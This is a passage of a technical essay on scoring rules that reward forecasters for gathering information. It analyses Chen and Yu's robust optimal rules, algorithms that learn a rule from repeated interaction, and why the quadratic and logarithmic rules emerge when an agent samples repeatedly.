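At ρ = 0.025, the log rule's worst gain is almost five times that of the rule that is supposed to be nearly optimal. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is additive: the rule's gain is within ε of the best, however small the best is. Chen and Yu put ε at no more than 0.04 for N = 50. The best worst-case gain cannot exceed 0.025 when ρ = 0.025, since a principal could achieve no more even with a known prior, and it cannot exceed 0.0341 when ρ = 0.25, since no rule does better on the coarse grid. A flat fee, which gives no incentive, is therefore also within 0.04 of the optimum in both simulations.

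Even a guaranteed error of 0.04 is too low, because it comes from the ex-post version of the first lemma, while the simulations use the ex-ante bound. For priors down to 0.01, the smallest posterior is 0.0075 or 0.00975, so L is above 100 and the guaranteed error is above 4. No gain can exceed 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for these runs. Reducing the guaranteed error to 0.001 would require an N above 100,000.

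The weak result at ρ = 0.025 comes from the spacing of the grid. The agent's two posteriors are 0.025 apart, and the corners of the computed H are about 0.02 apart. An agent with a prior of 0.021 moves to about 0.0205 or 0.0455. The lower posterior stays above the corner at 0.02, and the higher one only just passes the corner at 0.04. So the gains in Chen and Yu's plot peak at the grid priors and dip between them.

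If they had solved the program on the finer grid, the computed rule could not have done worse than the log rule in this test, because the log rule satisfies the same constraints. The finer program, with about 2,900 beliefs, is still manageable because for a yes-or-no event each belief needs to be compared only with its neighbours. This takes about 6,000 convexity conditions instead of nearly nine million.

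The coarse grid's own score is also more informative than the theorem. At ρ = 0.25, the best worst-case gain is at most 0.0341, so the computed rule's 0.0149 is at least 43 per cent of the optimum and the log rule's 0.0094 is at least 27 per cent. A principal who wants a simple formula might accept the log rule's smaller gain. Chen and Yu found that the computed curve gets closer to the log rule's as ρ falls from 1/4 to 1/64, which a theorem in their 2021 preprint helps explain.

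### Other sets of structures

The grid method works for any set of structures that has a small cover, meaning a short list of structures such that every member of the set is close to one on the list. When the only unknown is a single number, such as the prior, evenly spaced values of that number give a cover. Chen and Yu warn that finding a cover for a different set is the main difficulty, and that a general algorithm that assumed one "may appear vacuous". They offer their two lemmas as tools for finding covers.

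Chen and Yu also describe the problem as a zero-sum game in which the designer picks a rule and nature picks the structure with the smallest gain. Standard methods for learning to play such games apply if there is a fast way to find nature's best reply. But the sets of structures are often not convex, which makes the best reply hard to find in general. For example, a mixture of two ρ-correlated structures with different priors usually has four possible posteriors, so it is not in the family.

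### Learning the rule from experience

A principal who cannot even list the possible structures might learn a good rule by dealing with the agent repeatedly. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to study this. (This is Siyu Chen of Yale, not Yiling Chen.) In its model, the agent chooses among K levels of effort, each with its own private cost and its own distribution of posteriors. The principal wants to maximise profit, which is the value of the decision it makes with the forecast minus the payment.

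The principal can learn the posteriors by using proper rules, which lead the agent to report honestly. From these reports, the principal can estimate how often each belief occurs at each effort level. To learn the costs, the principal takes two rules that lead to different effort levels and searches for the mixture at which the agent switches from one level to the other. At that point, the difference in expected pay equals the difference in cost. The algorithm then targets the effort level with the highest optimistic estimate of profit, and mixes in some of a rule already known to produce that level as a precaution.

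Over T rounds, the total profit lost compared with always using the best rule grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per round therefore shrinks, but at this rate, making it ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

The algorithm needs to start with one working rule for each effort level. Chen and colleagues prove that without these rules, if there are at least three effort levels and three possible beliefs, every algorithm's total loss grows in proportion to T in some case. This is because the rules that produce the desired effort can be so few that a search never finds them. In easier cases, the principal can find the starting rules by trying rules at random or by offering the agent different shares of the decision's value.

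Wang, Li and Wang (2025), in *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification*, keep this model but aim only to find a good rule, regardless of losses during the search. Their algorithm comes within ε of the best profit with high probability after a number of rounds that grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ in the earlier analysis. Halving the error thus takes four times as many rounds instead of eight. Much of the improvement comes from a better stopping rule, which ends the search once the estimates for the chosen effort level are precise enough. They also show that fewer rounds suffice when the best effort level is clearly more profitable than the rest.

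Both algorithms assume that the principal can see which effort level the agent chose. To make this possible, Wang and colleagues suggest hosting the agent's online survey on the principal's own website or placing trusted employees among the interviewers. A conference chair cannot observe a reviewer's reading in these ways. And a principal who can see the effort could often pay for it directly, and would then need the scoring rule only to keep the report honest.

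The algorithm also requires the agent to respond to each round's rule without considering how its choice will affect later offers. An agent who understood the algorithm might pretend the work was costly to get better terms. Most forecasters also wouldn't stay long enough for the principal to learn much. At ε = 0.01, 1/ε² is 10,000 rounds, before accounting for the number of effort levels and signals.

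## When the agent can keep sampling: why the quadratic and log rules reappear

An agent may be able to keep gathering information, for example by flipping a coin again or reading another study. After each sample, the agent decides whether another is worth the effort, and the principal wants each further sample to be worth taking. Chen and Yu's 2021 theorems on the quadratic and log rules address this problem, but the published version omits these theorems.

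Chen and Yu's other motivating case is a prediction market in which forecasters report in turn, and each earns their own score minus the previous forecaster's. Late forecasters can add little, so the rule has to reward small improvements well.

### Each sample moves the forecast less

Suppose the agent starts with a uniform belief about a coin's bias. After n flips with k heads, it assigns probability x = (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. That flip is a ρ-correlated signal with ρ = 1/(n + 3), so the two possible posterior probabilities of heads after seeing it differ by 1/(n + 3), which is 0.1 after 7 flips and 0.01 after 97. The variance of the posterior probability is x(1 − x)/(n + 3)².

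Even a principal who knew x, and put the vertex of a V-shaped rule there, could offer a gain of only 1/(n + 3) under an ex-ante bound of 1. As n grows, the worst-case gain therefore falls to zero under every rule, so all rules tie under the max-min criterion. Chen and Yu instead divide a rule's worst-case gain over all agents with at most n samples so far by that of another rule, and let n go to infinity. The best rule is the one whose lowest ratio against any other rule is highest. When worst-case gains don't vanish, this criterion selects the same rules as the max-min problem.

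### A budget for curvature

Since a weak signal's gain is about half of H″(x) times the variance of the posterior, the principal would like H to curve sharply at every forecast, but the bound on payments limits how much curvature there can be. As with two possible priors, it is enough to consider curves that are symmetric about 0.5. For these,

H(0) − H(½) = ∫ t·H″(t) dt, with t running from 0 to ½.

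Under an ex-ante bound of 1, the left side is at most 1. Chen and Yu prove their theorems by subtracting the proposed optimum from a competing curve, but this bound leads to the same rules more directly.

In the first theorem, the principal knows only that the posterior's variance is at least some small v. Chen and Yu let v shrink in proportion to 1/n². The squared error of an estimate from n samples typically falls like 1/n, so the nth sample reduces it by about 1/n². The worst case has a variance of exactly v, because scaling down a signal's movements by a factor t multiplies the gain by at most t.

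The agent's forecast could be almost anywhere, so the worst case depends on the smallest value of H″. If that value is α, the integral above is at least α/8, so α can be at most 8. The quadratic rule has H″ = 8 everywhere. Any other smooth curve within the bound has H″ below 8 somewhere, and an agent whose forecast is there gains less than the 4v it would gain under the quadratic rule. The quadratic rule is therefore the unique optimum among smooth rules. Chen and Yu prove this for any finite number of outcomes.

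The second theorem is about the coin. Here the variance depends on the forecast, and the gain from one more flip is approximately

x(1 − x)·H″(x) / (2(n + 3)²).

If x(1 − x)H″(x) is at least c everywhere, then t·H″(t) is at least c/(1 − t), and the integral is at least c·ln 2. So c is at most 1/ln 2. The log rule, with H″(x) = 1/(x(1 − x) ln 2), is the only smooth rule that reaches this limit at every forecast.

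In both cases the best curvature at each forecast is inversely proportional to the variance of the signal there. This also explains why the computed rule in the previous section looked like a U when the signal's accuracy was the same for every prior. The variance of a weak signal of that kind is proportional to x²(1 − x)², so the curvature must rise faster towards 0 and 1 than the log rule's.

### The two rules after n flips

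The table gives the gain from the next flip, multiplied by (n + 3)², when n is large.

| Current forecast | Log rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.04 |

The quadratic rule gives a stronger incentive than the log rule for forecasts between about 0.24 and 0.76. At a forecast of 0.01, its gain is 4 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0396, about one-eighteenth of the log rule's.

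For example, suppose each flip costs 0.0001 and the agent looks one flip ahead. If heads and tails come up about equally often, the agent stops after 82 flips under the log rule and 97 under the quadratic rule. If every flip comes up tails, it stops after 73 flips under the log rule and only 32 under the quadratic rule. A principal who cares about rare events, such as the failure of a reliable machine, has good reason to prefer the log rule.

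The coin model is also the more convincing of the two. Repeated observations of a yes-or-no event move a forecast less when it is close to 0 or 1, so a variance bound that is the same at every forecast doesn't describe them.

### Where the log theorem stops

The coin theorem leaves out forecasts within a small margin of 0 and 1. The margin shrinks to zero as n grows, but more slowly than 1/n, so it always excludes an agent who has seen only tails, whose forecast is 1/(n + 2). For that agent, the log rule's gain is about 0.56/(n + 3)² instead of 0.72/(n + 3)².

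Without this exclusion, the set would include every forecast the agent could reach, and the log rule would no longer be optimal, achieving about 77 per cent of the best possible worst-case gain. A rule with about 30 per cent more curvature very close to 0 and 1 would make up the difference. The extra curvature would use almost none of the budget, because the budget weights curvature by t.

The restriction to smooth rules matters less if the principal has to choose one rule for all n. Under any fixed piecewise linear rule, once n is large enough, some agents' posteriors all lie on the same straight piece, and the gain is zero. But a principal who knows n can do better than the log rule, because the forecast then has only n + 1 possible values. Joining the log curve's points at those values with straight lines keeps its overall shape but puts a corner at each point, which roughly doubles the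 worst-case gain, to 1.44/(n + 3)². Chen and Yu computed the optimal curves for known n and found that they approach the log curve as n grows.

The result is weaker for a die with d > 2 sides than for a coin. The log rule's gain is about (d − 1)/(2 ln d) divided by (n + d + 1)², and Chen and Yu show that this is more than any rule can guarantee if its H is smooth all the way to the boundary, where some outcome has probability zero. That class includes the quadratic rule and the spherical rule, another standard proper rule. The log rule is outside the class because the slope of its H becomes infinite at the boundary. The theorem doesn't exclude a better rule that, like the log rule, is smooth only in the interior.

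For a coin, the gain at each forecast determines H″ there. A die is harder because the gain is a weighted sum of second derivatives in several directions, which doesn't determine the curve. Chen and Yu use a maximum principle, a result from differential equations, to show that a rival curve at least as good as the log rule would exceed the log rule's curve most on the boundary. They then repeat the argument on smaller and smaller faces until they reach a corner, where the rival would break the payment bound. The restriction is needed because moving to a face requires derivatives that extend to the boundary.

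All these results use the ex-ante bound. Under an ex-post bound of 1, the slope of a symmetric H can rise by at most 2 in total, and the same amount of curvature uses up the same share of that rise wherever it is. The quadratic rule, scaled to a curvature of 2, still has the highest minimum curvature. The log curve would need an infinite rise in slope, so the principal has to exclude forecasts that are too close to certainty. If forecasts run from 0.01 to 0.99, the best rule that treats them all equally has a gain of about 0.11/(n + 3)², less than a sixth of the log rule's gain under the ex-ante bound.

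### The link to ρ-correlated signals

The 2021 theorem explains why the computed rules approach the log rule as ρ falls. A further flip is a ρ-correlated signal, a small ρ corresponds to a large n, and the log rule is the best smooth rule in that limit. This explanation is an inference from the two texts. Chen and Yu do not draw it in either, and in the 2024 revision they mention only "an interesting potential connection".

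The computed rules are piecewise linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but a similar calculation does. The computation used a grid of priors 0.02 apart. Once ρ is below about 0.02, only one corner lies between each agent's two posteriors, and the gain is the jump in slope at that corner times ρπ(1 − π). To give every prior on the grid the same gain, the jumps must be proportional to 1/(π(1 − π)), as the log rule's curvature is.

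### Which rules can be uniquely optimal

Chen and Yu also study the converse question for an agent with a single signal, which is whether a given rule is the only optimal one for some set of structures. For this to hold, the rule's curve has to touch 0 somewhere and equal 1 at both ends, since otherwise the principal could tilt and stretch it to increase every gain. For piecewise linear rules, this condition is also sufficient.

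The proof builds a set of agents that fixes the curve's height at chosen beliefs. For each chosen belief θ, one agent rules out rival curves that are higher there. Its prior is θ, and its signal reveals the outcome with a small probability ε and otherwise reveals nothing, so its gain is ε(1 − H(θ)). If H(θ) = 0.6 and the worst-case gain is 0.05, then ε is 1/8, and any curve that is higher at θ gives this agent less than 0.05. A second agent rules out curves that are lower at θ. Its prior is where H equals 0, and its signal sometimes moves its belief to θ. Including both agents for every corner, and for one point inside each straight piece, determines the whole curve.

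The quadratic rule is never uniquely optimal in this one-signal problem. Suppose it is optimal for some set of agents, with a worst-case gain of 0.05. An agent with prior x can gain at most 1 − H(x), so no agent in the set has a prior where H exceeds 0.95. This rules out priors below about 0.013, so the principal can replace the curve between 0 and 0.013 with a straight line. The change raises H only at beliefs that might be posteriors but cannot be priors, so no agent's gain falls, and the new rule is optimal too.

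The same argument applies to every strictly convex curve, including the log rule's. It doesn't contradict the theorems about repeated sampling, because in that setting the worst-case gain and the length of the stretch that the principal could straighten both shrink to zero.

Almost any piecewise linear rule is optimal for some set of agents, so a proof that a rule is optimal is a reason to use it only if that set resembles the agents the principal will meet.

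### Other arguments for and against the quadratic rule

Kent Osband had already derived a quadratic rule in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989). His forecaster chooses how much to refine a forecast, at what Liu and Saona describe as a constant cost per unit of precision. According to Li and colleagues, his principal wants to minimise a quadratic loss, and the best rule is quadratic because Osband puts extra constraints on the rules he allows. Chen and Yu get the quadratic rule without such constraints, but only in the limit of weak signals.

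Eric Neyman, Georgy Noarov and Matthew Weinberg study a setting closer to the coin model in *Binary Scoring Rules That Incentivize Precision* (2021). Their forecaster starts with a uniform prior, buys flips one at a time and decides when to stop. As Li and colleagues summarise it, each rule has an "incentivization index", and a rule with a higher index leads to a smaller forecast error when flips become very cheap. Neyman and his co-authors find the rule with the highest index. Chen and Yu note that this work doesn't bound the payments and that its objective combines payment with accuracy.

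The log rule's large advantage in worst-case gain disappears if the principal cares about average accuracy instead. If a flip costs c, the gain formula implies that the agent stops after roughly √(x(1 − x)H″(x)/(2c)) flips. The squared error of the agent's estimate is then about x(1 − x) divided by that number. Averaged over coins whose bias is uniformly distributed, the error is about 0.196√c under both the log and quadratic rules. Compared with the log rule, the quadratic rule motivates fewer flips of lopsided coins but more flips of nearly fair ones, which are the hardest to estimate.

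Li and colleagues report less favourable results for the quadratic rule. It can fall arbitrarily far short of the best rule for a known structure, and it is only within a factor of 32 of the best guarantee when the structure is unknown. These results are compatible with Chen and Yu's theorem because the comparisons are different.

For a known structure, Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule achieves at least a fraction σ of the best possible gain, where σ is the standard deviation of the posterior. If the posteriors are 0.5 + σ and 0.5 − σ with equal probability, the fraction is exactly σ. After 97 flips of a coin that seems fair, σ for the next flip is about 0.005, so the quadratic rule provides half a per cent of the best possible incentive. But the best incentive comes from a V-shaped rule with its vertex at the agent's current forecast, and the principal would have to move that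 vertex after every flip. Chen and Yu compare the quadratic rule only with other fixed rules.

When the prior is unknown, the two papers group agents differently. Li and colleagues group together structures for which the best rule has the same gain, c. Within a group, the posterior's variance can be as low as c² if the prior is 0.5, but must be close to 4c² or more if the prior is near 0 or 1. The quadratic rule therefore has more curvature near the ends than necessary. A rule with H″(x) = 1/max{x, 1 − x}² moves some of that curvature to the middle, and for small c it guarantees about 2c², twice as much as the quadratic rule. No rule within the ex-post bound can do better in that limit, so the actual factor for weak signals is 2 rather than 32. Chen and Yu's first theorem assumes the same minimum variance at every prior, which removes the reason to favour the middle.
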